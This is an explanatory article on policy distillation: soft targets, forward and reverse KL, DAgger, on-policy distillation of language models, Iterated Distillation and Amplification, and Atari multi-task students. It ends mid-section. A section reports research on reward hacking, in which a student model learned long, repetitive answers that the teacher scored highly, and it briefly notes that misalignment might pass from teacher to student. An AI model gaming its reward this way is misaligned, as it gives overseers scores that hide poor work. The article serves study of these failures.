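# Distilling expert policies into one generalist agent, and Iterated Distillation and Amplification

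## What it means to distil a policy

In machine learning, distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another model or system, the teacher. It began as a way to compress a large neural network, or a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, which may give good answers but cost too much to run for millions of users. A smaller network trained on those answers can come close to them at a fraction of the cost. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the technique its name and usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators.

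Developers now also use distillation when their users need a single fast model but they have several agents that each do one thing well, or one agent that does well only after a slow search through possible moves. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) used it to combine several agents when building its DeepSeek-V4 language models. It trained a separate expert for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding and instruction following, and then trained one model to reproduce what all the experts do. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), most leading laboratories took this route because when they trained one model on the domains in sequence, the skills from one stage tended to degrade during the next. The teachers in these projects are usually the same size as the student, and their advantage comes from specialisation.

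In such cases the student copies a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its next action given what it has seen so far. A Go program's policy maps a board position to a move. A language model's policy maps the text so far to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In most current systems the policy assigns a probability to every available action, and the system then picks one. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, recorded step by step, such as a whole game of Go or a full solution to a mathematics problem.

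There are two broad ways to train a policy. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes attempts, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and training raises the probability of the actions that led to high rewards. The agent can discover behaviour nobody demonstrated, but a single number gives little guidance about a long attempt. In imitation learning, the agent sees what a competent demonstrator did in each situation, and training raises the probability of doing the same. This gives guidance at every step but requires a competent demonstrator. Policy distillation is imitation learning in which developers can consult the demonstrator, called the teacher, as often as they like, and can often read the probability it assigns to every action. A teacher trained in one domain is a specialist, and a student policy meant to perform well in all the specialists' domains is a generalist.

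### Soft targets

An ordinary training label for a photograph records only the right answer. A trained teacher network also gives small probabilities to the wrong answers, and Hinton and colleagues pointed out that these are informative. For example, the chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck is tiny, but still many times larger than the chance of mistaking it for a carrot. They called the teacher's full distribution a soft target and the single correct label a hard target. A student trained on soft targets learns which things the teacher treats as similar, and so learns something of how the teacher will handle new cases.

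There is a practical difficulty. A good teacher is often almost certain, and then the informative numbers are too small to affect training. An image of a handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. The remedy is to flatten the distribution. A network first computes a raw score *z* for each option and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

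$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only options, raising *T* to 10 would turn the probabilities in this example into roughly 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09, which a student can learn from. The student trains at the same high temperature, then runs at 1 when in use.

Soft targets can greatly reduce the amount of data a student needs. Hinton and colleagues measured how often a speech-recognition network classified short slices of audio correctly. Trained on all the data with hard targets, it reached 58.9%. Trained on 3% of the data, it reached 44.5% with hard targets and 57.0% with soft ones. The teacher that produced the soft targets had been trained on the whole training set, so part of the student's gain came indirectly from the other 97% of the data.

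In a second experiment from the same work, the researchers removed every 3 from the images of handwritten digits used to train the student. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about them indirectly, from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

Soft targets seem to do more than discourage overconfidence. Label smoothing, a standard technique, also discourages it, but without a teacher. It takes a little probability from the right answer and spreads it evenly over all the others. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) compared label smoothing with distillation for language models. Distillation from a teacher of 3.8 billion parameters helped most on hard tokens, whereas smoothing should help most on easy ones, where a model is most prone to overconfidence. The paper measured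 the effect of distillation but only calculated that of smoothing. Still, the opposite trends are hard to explain if the two methods have the same effect.

Soft targets can even carry particular facts. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a teacher memorised a set of examples and students trained on only some of them. On the held-out examples, a student trained on the teacher's soft labels scored about 50%, compared with about 30% for one trained on class labels alone, which was no better than a trivial baseline.

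*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2015) tested whether the same advantage holds for choosing actions. The teachers were networks that had learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, and the students had the same architecture. Some students learned to predict the teacher's single best action at each moment, while others learned from a full distribution over actions.

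| Game | Student's score as % of teacher's, from single best action | From full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| Freeway | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Pong | 94.9 | 100.9 |
| Q*bert | 147.6 | 155.0 |

Training on the full distribution worked best in all four games, though the margin in Freeway was small. Rusu and colleagues argue that when two actions are nearly equal in value, an imperfect teacher's preference between them may be noise, and a student that learns only the preferred action also learns that noise. These teachers output an estimate of future reward for each action, and the estimates are often close together, so the researchers had to sharpen the distribution with a temperature of 0.01, whereas Hinton's group had softened it for images.

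### Two measures of the gap

To train a student on a distribution, developers need a number for how far it is from the teacher. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. Write *q*(*a*) for the teacher's probability of action *a* and *π*(*a*) for the student's:

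$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_a q(a)\,\ln\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$$

Forward KL averages over what the teacher would do, while reverse KL averages over what the student would do. Ordinary training on soft targets uses forward KL. Its cross-entropy loss equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out the teacher's distribution is. This entropy does not depend on the student, so reducing the loss is equivalent to reducing the forward KL (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*).

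A teacher might rate two actions as equally good and a third as poor, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Student A always chooses the first action, while student B spreads its choices evenly.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Student A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Student B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

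B is a much better copy than A by forward KL. Nearly all of A's score comes from action 2, which the teacher takes about half the time and A almost never takes. That term is 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.01), or about 1.91, and the other two terms bring the total down a little. By reverse KL, A is slightly better. This formula weights each action by how often the student takes it, so A's low probability for action 2 barely affects its score, while B's score rises because it chooses the poor third action a third of the time. A's lead widens as the teacher's probability for the third action falls. If the teacher gave that action 0.002 and split the rest evenly between the other two, B's reverse KL would rise to about 1.44 and A's would stay near 0.64.

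The choice between the two measures doesn't matter if the student can match its teacher exactly, since both then reach zero at the same policy. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that the two also push a student in nearly the same direction once it is close to the teacher. The choice matters when the student is too small to represent the teacher's policy or starts far from it. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that this is normal for language models, because their vocabularies are large and students are often much smaller than their teachers.

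When a student can't match its teacher exactly, how it falls short therefore depends on the measure. Under forward KL, it tends to cover everything the teacher might do, along with some actions in between that the teacher avoids. Under reverse KL, it tends to settle on one thing the teacher does often and drop the rest. Zucchet and Linderman quantify the first tendency by showing that, at the end of training with forward KL, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the remaining forward KL. Student B fits this rule, since the teacher's entropy of 0.78 plus the remaining KL of 0.32 equals 1.10, the entropy of an even three-way spread. Reverse KL has no such rule. It usually makes the student narrower than the teacher, although in Zucchet and Linderman's simplest simulations it made the student broader when the teacher was too hard to imitate.

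Which failure is worse depends on the task. If action 3 loses the game, student B loses it one time in three and student A one time in a hundred, even though B has a much lower forward KL. But if actions 1 and 2 are two styles of answer that users want, or two approaches that later reinforcement learning should explore, student A has dropped one of them.

Published comparisons differ on whether forward or reverse KL works better. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) distilled a language model of 1.82 billion parameters into one of 546 million and found forward KL better, with a cross-entropy of 2.42 on text against 2.70 for reverse KL (lower is better). That measure favours forward KL because cross-entropy on text tests coverage. The 2026 paper on diversity-aware reverse KL reports that recent methods for language models increasingly use reverse KL because it performs better in practice.

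The two measures also correspond to the two kinds of training described earlier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that fine-tuning a model on example answers minimises forward KL, and that reinforcement learning with the common penalty for drifting from the starting model minimises a reverse KL. It also argues that reverse KL preserves more of what a model already knew, though forward KL's tendency to cover the target might suggest the opposite. Its explanation is that forward KL pulls probability away from old behaviour to cover a new target, while reverse KL can shift one part of the policy and leave the rest in place.

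Developers also have to choose whose rollouts to use when comparing the student with the teacher. This choice is separate from the direction of the KL. On-policy distillation uses the student's rollouts.

### Where a better teacher comes from

Distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student in some respect, and there are three main ways to get one. The first is to train specialists, which Hinton's group tried in 2015 on an internal Google collection of 100 million images with 15,000 labels. They trained 61 specialists, each on a group of easily confused categories, and raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1% by using them alongside the general model. The group had not yet shown how to distil the specialists back into a single network, a step that DeepSeek and others now perform.

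Search is the second source. A policy often chooses better when it looks ahead through many possible continuations than when it acts at once, so a model can learn from the choices it makes with search, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero did.

The third source is a person assisted by copies of the model, as in Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA), a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The person solves problems by handing parts of them to many copies of the current model. IDA then trains a new model to imitate the whole team, and repeats the process with the new model. The aim is a model that becomes more capable with each round and remains aligned, meaning it still tries to do what its overseers want.

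Being aligned in this sense is different from being capable. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano called a system aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do", whether or not it succeeds. *What is the alignment problem?* makes a similar distinction based on performance. It calls a system capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. A system may fail because it lacks capability or alignment.

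In Go, the difference between capability and alignment is easy to miss because people judge a program only by whether it wins. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) illustrates the difference with two imaginary programs. The first is best understood as trying to win but loses to moderately skilled opponents, so it is aligned but not very capable. The second combines a powerful search with a network that rates board positions more or less arbitrarily. It skilfully steers its games towards positions that the network rates highly, which need not be winning ones, so it is capable but badly aligned.

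A KL score measures how much the student's choices differ from the teacher's, so it doesn't distinguish a student that has become weaker from one that has begun to pursue something else. AlexMennen expected distillation to cause a little of both in AlphaGo Zero, since the network only approximates the result of the search, but argued that the program improved anyway because each new round of search more than made up for the loss.

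## Learning from the teacher's attempts or from the student's own

In off-policy distillation, the teacher attempts the tasks and the student learns to predict what the teacher did at each step. In on-policy distillation, the student attempts the tasks and the teacher scores its steps. Off-policy distillation is simpler, because developers can record the teacher's attempts once and reuse them, but the student trains only on situations the teacher gets into.

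### Errors that compound

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. When the program learned only from a human expert's laps, extra laps did not reduce its falls. The expert's laps were nearly all alike, so it could learn little from them about how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the same kind of training often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert was a planning algorithm that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of getting free.

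A policy's actions affect what it sees next. A small error puts the student in a state slightly unlike its training data, where it is more likely to err again, and the second error takes it further away. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that a task has *T* steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the student disagrees with the teacher with probability *ε* in the states the teacher visits. If *J* is the expected total cost of a rollout, then

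$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of *T* comes from the student's *T* chances to make a first error, and the other from the up to *T* steps that each error can spoil. The bound holds whatever happens after an error, so it covers the worst case, which some tasks reach.

For example, take a task of 100 steps in which the student has a 1% chance of a first error at each step. If it never recovers, the expected number of steps off course is

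$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37$$

If the student recovers immediately, the expected number of steps off course is 100 × 0.01, or one. The effect of task length is clearest at a smaller error rate. At 0.1% per step, a student that never recovers spends about 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course. With immediate recovery, that number only doubles.

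### Labelling the states the student reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the teacher's rollouts and train a first student on them.
2. Let the student act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Get the teacher's choice of action for each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new student on the whole set, and return to step 2.

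When the student makes mistakes, the training data now includes examples of how to correct them. On the floating track, DAgger collected one lap of new data per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off.

The corresponding bound, leaving out a constant, is

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here *ε* is the disagreement in the states the student visits, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher could recover quickly from the student's mistakes, *u* is small and the bound is linear in *T*. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the task, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger also needs a teacher that developers can consult in any state the student reaches, a student able to match the teacher in those states, and a number of rounds roughly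 proportional to *uT*.

Later theory suggests that training on the teacher's rollouts is less fragile than the quadratic bound implies. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies students trained with the log loss, the usual loss for language models. Suppose the student can represent the teacher's policy and uses the same parameters at every step, and the teacher always takes the same action in the same state. Then the chance that the student leaves the teacher's path anywhere in a rollout depends on the number of training rollouts but not on their length. The student's total shortfall in reward therefore grows only linearly with length, and DAgger-like methods can't improve on this without further assumptions. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task once it was adjusted for the larger rewards available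 in longer tasks.

But language models usually choose their tokens at random from a distribution, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable with such teachers. They also acknowledge that learning from the student's own states may help in practice for reasons their theory leaves out.

### On-policy distillation for language models

When the student is a language model, a wrong step in a mathematics solution stays in the text, and the teacher's own solution doesn't show how to continue from it. On-policy distillation trains the student on exactly such texts. It works like DAgger, except that the teacher supplies probabilities instead of a single correct action, and each batch normally comes from the latest version of the student:

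1. The student writes an answer to each prompt in a batch, one token at a time.
2. The teacher processes each answer and computes the probability that it would have given to every token, given the text before it.
3. For each token, the training program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's.
4. The program adjusts the student to make tokens with a positive difference more likely and tokens with a negative difference less likely. The updated student then writes the next batch.

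The teacher writes nothing, so it needs only one pass through each answer, and it can score answers that the student hasn't finished.

*On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The student, with 4 billion parameters, treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic, when the right answer was zero because they melt. The teacher, with 235 billion, penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases by giving them low probabilities. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

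Subtracting the log-probabilities is equivalent to reducing the reverse KL. With *q* and *π* as before and *h* for the text so far, this is

$$D = \sum_a \pi(a|h)\left[\ln \pi(a|h) - \ln q(a|h)\right]$$

Training needs the gradient of *D* with respect to the student's parameters. By the product rule,

$$\nabla D = \sum_a \nabla\pi(a|h)\left[\ln \pi(a|h) - \ln q(a|h)\right] + \sum_a \pi(a|h)\,\nabla\ln\pi(a|h)$$

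Each term of the last sum equals ∇*π*(*a*|*h*), and the probabilities always add up to 1, so that sum is zero. Replacing ∇*π* with *π*∇ln *π* in the first sum turns it into an average over the student's own choices:

$$-\nabla D = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\ln q(a|h) - \ln \pi(a|h)\big)\,\nabla\ln\pi(a|h)\Big]$$

This has the form of the policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning, which multiplies ∇ln *π* by a reward. The reward is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6. Developers can therefore reuse their reinforcement learning software and change only where the reward comes from.

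The derivation treats the text so far as fixed, although each token affects everything the student writes after it. An exact gradient for whole answers would also credit each token with the differences at later tokens. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that current systems ignore those later differences, and Thinking Machines Lab found no practical gain from including them.

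### Scoring one token or the whole vocabulary

The gradient is an average over every token the student might have generated, but the version of the method that needs the least compute estimates it from only the token the student did generate. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and *KL for a KL* (2026) links the noise to unstable training.

The reward from a single token doesn't reflect the teacher's probabilities for the other actions. In the earlier example, student A has probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, against the teacher's 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. It nearly always picks action 1 and gets a reward of ln(0.49/0.98), or −0.69. As Song and Zheng explain, a negative reward raises the raw scores of the other actions in proportion to the student's current probabilities for them. Those probabilities are equal here, so the good action 2 and the poor action 3 gain equally. The large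 reward of 3.89 that separates the two comes only when the student picks action 2, which happens one time in a hundred.

The full-vocabulary version compares the two models' probabilities for every possible token. In this example it raises action 2's raw score about 3.4 times as much as action 3's at every update. It uses a lot of memory, because a Qwen3 model has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens and a long answer has thousands of positions. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) reduces memory use by processing the vocabulary in blocks, which gives the exact result without storing every probability at once.

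The top-*k* version is a compromise that compares only the *k* tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. *OPRD* (2026) describes a form that rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, while *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) pools all other tokens into one category and finds little benefit from raising *k* beyond a moderate value. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) instead computes a forward KL over the teacher's top tokens, and finds that 16 of them hold most of the probability.

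| Version | Teacher's output for each position | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 1 probability | Noisy gradient |
| Top-*k* | *k* probabilities, such as 16 | Biased gradient, since it loses detail about other tokens |
| Full vocabulary | About 150,000 probabilities for Qwen3 | Memory |

Using more of the distribution seems to help. *DOPD* (2026) found that results improved steadily from the sampled token to top-*k* to the full vocabulary. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 84.1 and 60.0 on two measures with the full vocabulary, and 82.1 and 57.3 with the sampled token. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) reports that the single-token signal can also make a student's answers less varied. In a theoretical analysis, *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu and Wei, 2026) shows that seeing one probability instead of the full distribution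 creates an extra statistical difficulty when the student produces the rollouts, but does not worsen the best achievable learning rate when the teacher produces them.

### What it costs compared with the alternatives

Thinking Machines Lab tested the sampled-token version on mathematics. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, off-policy on 400,000 problems with solutions written by a larger model. The trained model scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of American mathematics competition problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, then raised the score to 70%.

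The company estimated that off-policy training would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. This training would take about 9 times as much computation as the on-policy stage if the teacher's solutions already exist, and about 30 times as much if the teacher must first write them. Both ratios depend on extrapolating the trend from the first 400,000 prompts, and that trend might have levelled off.

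For reinforcement learning, the company relied on results from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose 2025 technical report on Qwen3 compares two ways of improving a model after off-policy distillation. GPQA-Diamond is a test of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
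| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation reached higher scores than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the time. Its advantage comes from the teacher's guidance at every token, but reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher. Thinking Machines Lab's totals include the compute used to run the teacher but not to train it, so the savings matter most to developers who already have a strong teacher or can use one to train many students.

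It is less certain how much of the advantage over off-policy training comes from using the student's rollouts. Yang and colleagues distilled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, which initially averaged 8.8% on four mathematics benchmarks. Off-policy training raised the average to 13.5%, compared with 23.1% for on-policy distillation. But the two methods also used different losses, so the rollouts may not explain the whole difference. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the rollouts and the direction of the KL separately. It found that the choice of rollouts had a limited effect in its settings, and a much smaller one with forward KL than with reverse KL. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues that a fixed collection of the student's rollouts often works better than fresh ones, and using one would also reduce the compute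 needed for training.

### How far the gains reach

A student may match its teacher on the training problems but not elsewhere. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) first tested whether the difficulty of the training problems matters. They trained students on 25,000 mathematics problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts, on 25,000 that it had never solved, or on a random selection. The final accuracies were nearly identical, and even grade-school problems produced over 80% of the usual gain. Li and colleagues conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning, which the teacher's token probabilities reveal even when the teacher can't reach the right answer.

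Whether the teacher and student were trained from the same starting model mattered much more than how difficult the problems were. Students that shared a starting model with their teachers nearly matched them on Chinese mathematics, multi-part problems and coding, even though they had trained only on short mathematics problems in English. Students whose teachers came from a different starting model improved mainly on the kind of problem they had trained on. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter student learned much less from a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a different starting model than from a weaker teacher with the same one.

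*Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It compares same-origin teachers produced by reinforcement learning with larger teachers that transferred little to the same students. The same-origin teachers' strongest corrections tended to fall on sentence openings and on steps that manage the reasoning, while those of the larger teachers fell more often on technical content such as digits. The runs also differed in how much the corrections at different tokens reinforced one another or cancelled out.

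Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They used reinforcement learning to train mathematics teachers from Qwen3-8B, then distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of the same model. The students reached 97.1% of their teachers' average score on two easier benchmarks, but on three harder ones they scored 8.6 percentage points below the original Qwen3-8B.

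The teachers had fallen 11.4 points on the harder benchmarks, so the students may have inherited much of the loss. The researchers also classed a benchmark as familiar only if every teacher had kept at least 97% of its original score there, which made some loss on the remaining benchmarks likely by construction. But weak teachers don't explain all of the loss. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, which was generally better than the student on the harder problems, the student still ended 3.0 points below its starting level on them.

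These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. A student with the same origin as its teacher seems to become more like it across many domains, including those where the teacher is worse. In their experiments, one student got worse at science because its mathematics teacher was weaker there, and misaligned behaviour might spread in a similar way. Qwen3-32B has a different origin from Qwen3-8B, so Li and colleagues' findings would predict weaker transfer beyond the training problems.

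Broader training data can help. Wang and colleagues kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher and replaced 10% of the grade-school questions with ones from a wider collection. The student then beat its starting level on all five benchmarks. The original problem did not appear in a small preliminary run with a 235-billion-parameter model, so it may shrink as models grow.

On-policy distillation may also make a student more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a same-origin teacher and raised its accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%. They gave the original and trained students hundreds of attempts at each problem. After extra attempts and manual checks, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The teacher can reward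 a good step only if the student writes it, so steps the student never writes get little direct encouragement. Thinking Machines Lab makes a related point about knowledge, and trains models on new material off-policy before on-policy distillation.

### High scores for degenerate answers

Cui and colleagues also studied a run that went badly wrong. The teacher was Qwen3-4B, and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model not yet trained to follow instructions or reason at length.

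| | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The training loss, the usual measure, fell as smoothly as in a successful run, so the problem could not be detected from it. But the cause was visible in the original student's answers before training. When the researchers ranked those answers by the teacher's average score, the top tenth were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. Training made such answers common, though the student had rarely written them before.

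This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. The ice-cube example suggests how it can happen. Once a text has repeated a phrase several times, another repetition is the most predictable continuation, so a teacher that would never have started the loop may still give high probabilities to the tokens inside it. Each token's reward doesn't depend on what comes later, so the student loses little reward by entering the loop. Thinking Machines Lab had called reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low value always means the teacher gives the behaviour a high probability. A repetitive answer can meet that condition and still be bad, because a teacher's probabilities are a poor guide to quality in texts that it would never produce.

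Cui and colleagues tried two remedies without changing the teacher. When they excluded answers that hit the length limit from training, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers remained. When they started from a student that had first trained on example solutions, the collapse never occurred and accuracy reached 16.4%. Hong and colleagues found the same benefit from off-policy preparation in Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. Preparation sometimes barely changed a student's accuracy by itself, but it made the student's answers coherent enough for the teacher's corrections to be useful. Both groups' results suggest that distillation works best when off-policy training comes before on-policy training.

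### Going beyond the teacher

Ordinary on-policy distillation aims to match the teacher, so the teacher's ability usually limits the student's. Yang and colleagues proposed Generalized On-Policy Distillation (G-OPD) to get past this limit. It adds a reference model, usually the student before training, with probabilities *π*<sub>ref</sub>. Reducing the reverse KL is then the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln\frac{q}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

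The first term rewards answers that the teacher makes more likely than the reference model does. The second penalises the student for drifting from the reference model. Ordinary distillation weights the two equally, while G-OPD multiplies the first by a factor *λ*. The best policy then satisfies

$$\ln \pi = \ln q + (\lambda - 1)(\ln q - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \text{constant}$$

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. With *λ* above 1, the student continues in the direction that took the reference model to the teacher. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, then with two possible answers and *λ* = 1.25 the student's target is 0.85.

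Yang and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using a teacher they had trained from the same model by reinforcement learning. The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% |
| Teacher after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning | 46.9% |
| Student, ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5% |
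| Student, *λ* = 1.25 | 48.0% |

The student passed its teacher by two points, and training the teacher for longer did not close the gap. In coding, the student averaged 62.1% and the teacher 61.2%. The method also worked when one student learned from both a mathematics teacher and a coding teacher. With a much larger teacher of 30 billion parameters, *λ* = 1.25 raised the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter student to 25.4%, from 23.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation, but the student remained well below the teacher's 59.7%.

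A larger *λ* also increases the risk of reward hacking. The students' answers became longer as *λ* rose, and at 1.5 training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then learns to produce tokens to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the reference model does, even where this difference is unrelated to quality.

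## Combining specialists in games and robotics

Researchers first used distillation to merge several agents into one on Atari games. Two groups published the idea in November 2015, on the same day according to the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Rusu and colleagues at Google DeepMind called their version policy distillation. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) at the University of Toronto presented theirs in *Actor-Mimic*. Both groups' teachers were deep Q-networks (DQNs), the reward-estimating networks described earlier, each trained on a single game.

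### One network for many Atari games

Rusu and colleagues distilled ten DQNs into a student with four times as many parameters as any one of them. The teachers took turns playing, and the student learned to predict their action probabilities. The games shared most of the student's network, but each had its own small output section, which a label selected. Across the ten games, the geometric mean of the student's scores relative to its teachers' was 89.3%. The student outscored its teacher in five games.

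Parisotto and colleagues trained a student that was no larger than a single expert and used one set of outputs for all its eight games. The student trained on its own play, an early case of on-policy distillation, and the researchers found that this worked better than training on the experts' play. The student's play became stable after about 5 million frames per game, whereas the experts had trained for up to 50 million.

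The paper describes this student as close to expert level on seven of the eight games, which is generous. Its average score was 59% of the expert's in Crazy Climber, 68% in Space Invaders and 28% in Seaquest. The geometric mean across all eight games is about 87%, but it falls to about 73% without Atlantis, where the student averaged 288% of the score of an expert whose play varied wildly.

Five games appear in both experiments:

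| Game | Ten-game student, % of teacher's score | Eight-game student, % of teacher's score |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 71.1 | 127.0 |
| Enduro | 128.9 | 109.1 |
| Pong | 99.6 | 78.0 |
| Seaquest | 154.7 | 27.5 |
| Space Invaders | 31.8 | 68.4 |

Parisotto and colleagues suspected that their Seaquest expert played too badly to be a useful teacher. But Rusu and colleagues' Seaquest teacher was not strong either, and their student easily beat it. Another possible reason is that Parisotto's group used a temperature of 1, while Rusu's group used 0.01 to sharpen the teachers' distributions. At a temperature of 1, actions with similar estimates get similar probabilities, so the student may have had little to copy.

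Training one DQN on all the games at once, the obvious alternative to distillation, worked badly. On three games, Rusu and colleagues' jointly trained DQN reached 83.5% of the single-game scores, while a distilled student of the same size reached 116.9%. When they trained a DQN jointly on ten games, it did no better than chance on most of them. Parisotto and colleagues' joint DQN learned Boxing and Enduro reasonably well but made little progress in Breakout or Pong.

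Part of the trouble is that games give rewards of different sizes and at different rates, so a DQN's estimates can be much larger in one game than in another. Training penalises the square of the error. If the estimates in one game are ten times as large, the same proportional error is penalised a hundred times as much, so training mostly improves the estimates for that game. Distillation reduces this problem because the teachers' action probabilities always lie between 0 and 1.

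Interference is harder to remove. When games share parameters, an update that improves play in one can worsen it in another. Parisotto and colleagues tried giving each game its own upper layers in the joint DQN, but this hardly helped. To test whether old skills helped with new games, they also distilled 13 games into a larger student and used it as the starting point for a new DQN. After 2 million frames of Breakout, this DQN averaged 102 points, compared with 5 for one that started from random parameters. But pretraining hurt in Robotank, a first-person tank game unlike any of the 13. After 10 million frames, the pretrained DQN scored 23 and the randomly initialized one scored 34.

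A shared network may also be too small for everything it has to learn. Rusu and colleagues tested this indirectly by distilling single games into smaller students. Students with a quarter of the teacher's parameters averaged 108% of their teachers' scores, and those with 4% still averaged 84%. Space Invaders was the exception, with its score falling from 79% to 21%. The three games in which the smallest students did worst (Space Invaders, Beamrider and Breakout) were also the three worst for the ten-game student, so a lack of capacity probably lowered the scores in those games. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, since Parisotto's smaller student did better in two of them relative to its experts.

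### Sharing skills and outgrowing the teacher

In both methods, the specialists finished training before the student began. They couldn't learn from one another, and the student was trained only to copy them. Two later DeepMind methods changed this.

Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, trained the specialists and the student together. Each task *i* has its own policy *π<sub>i</sub>*, and all tasks have a shared policy *π*<sub>0</sub>. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, training maximises

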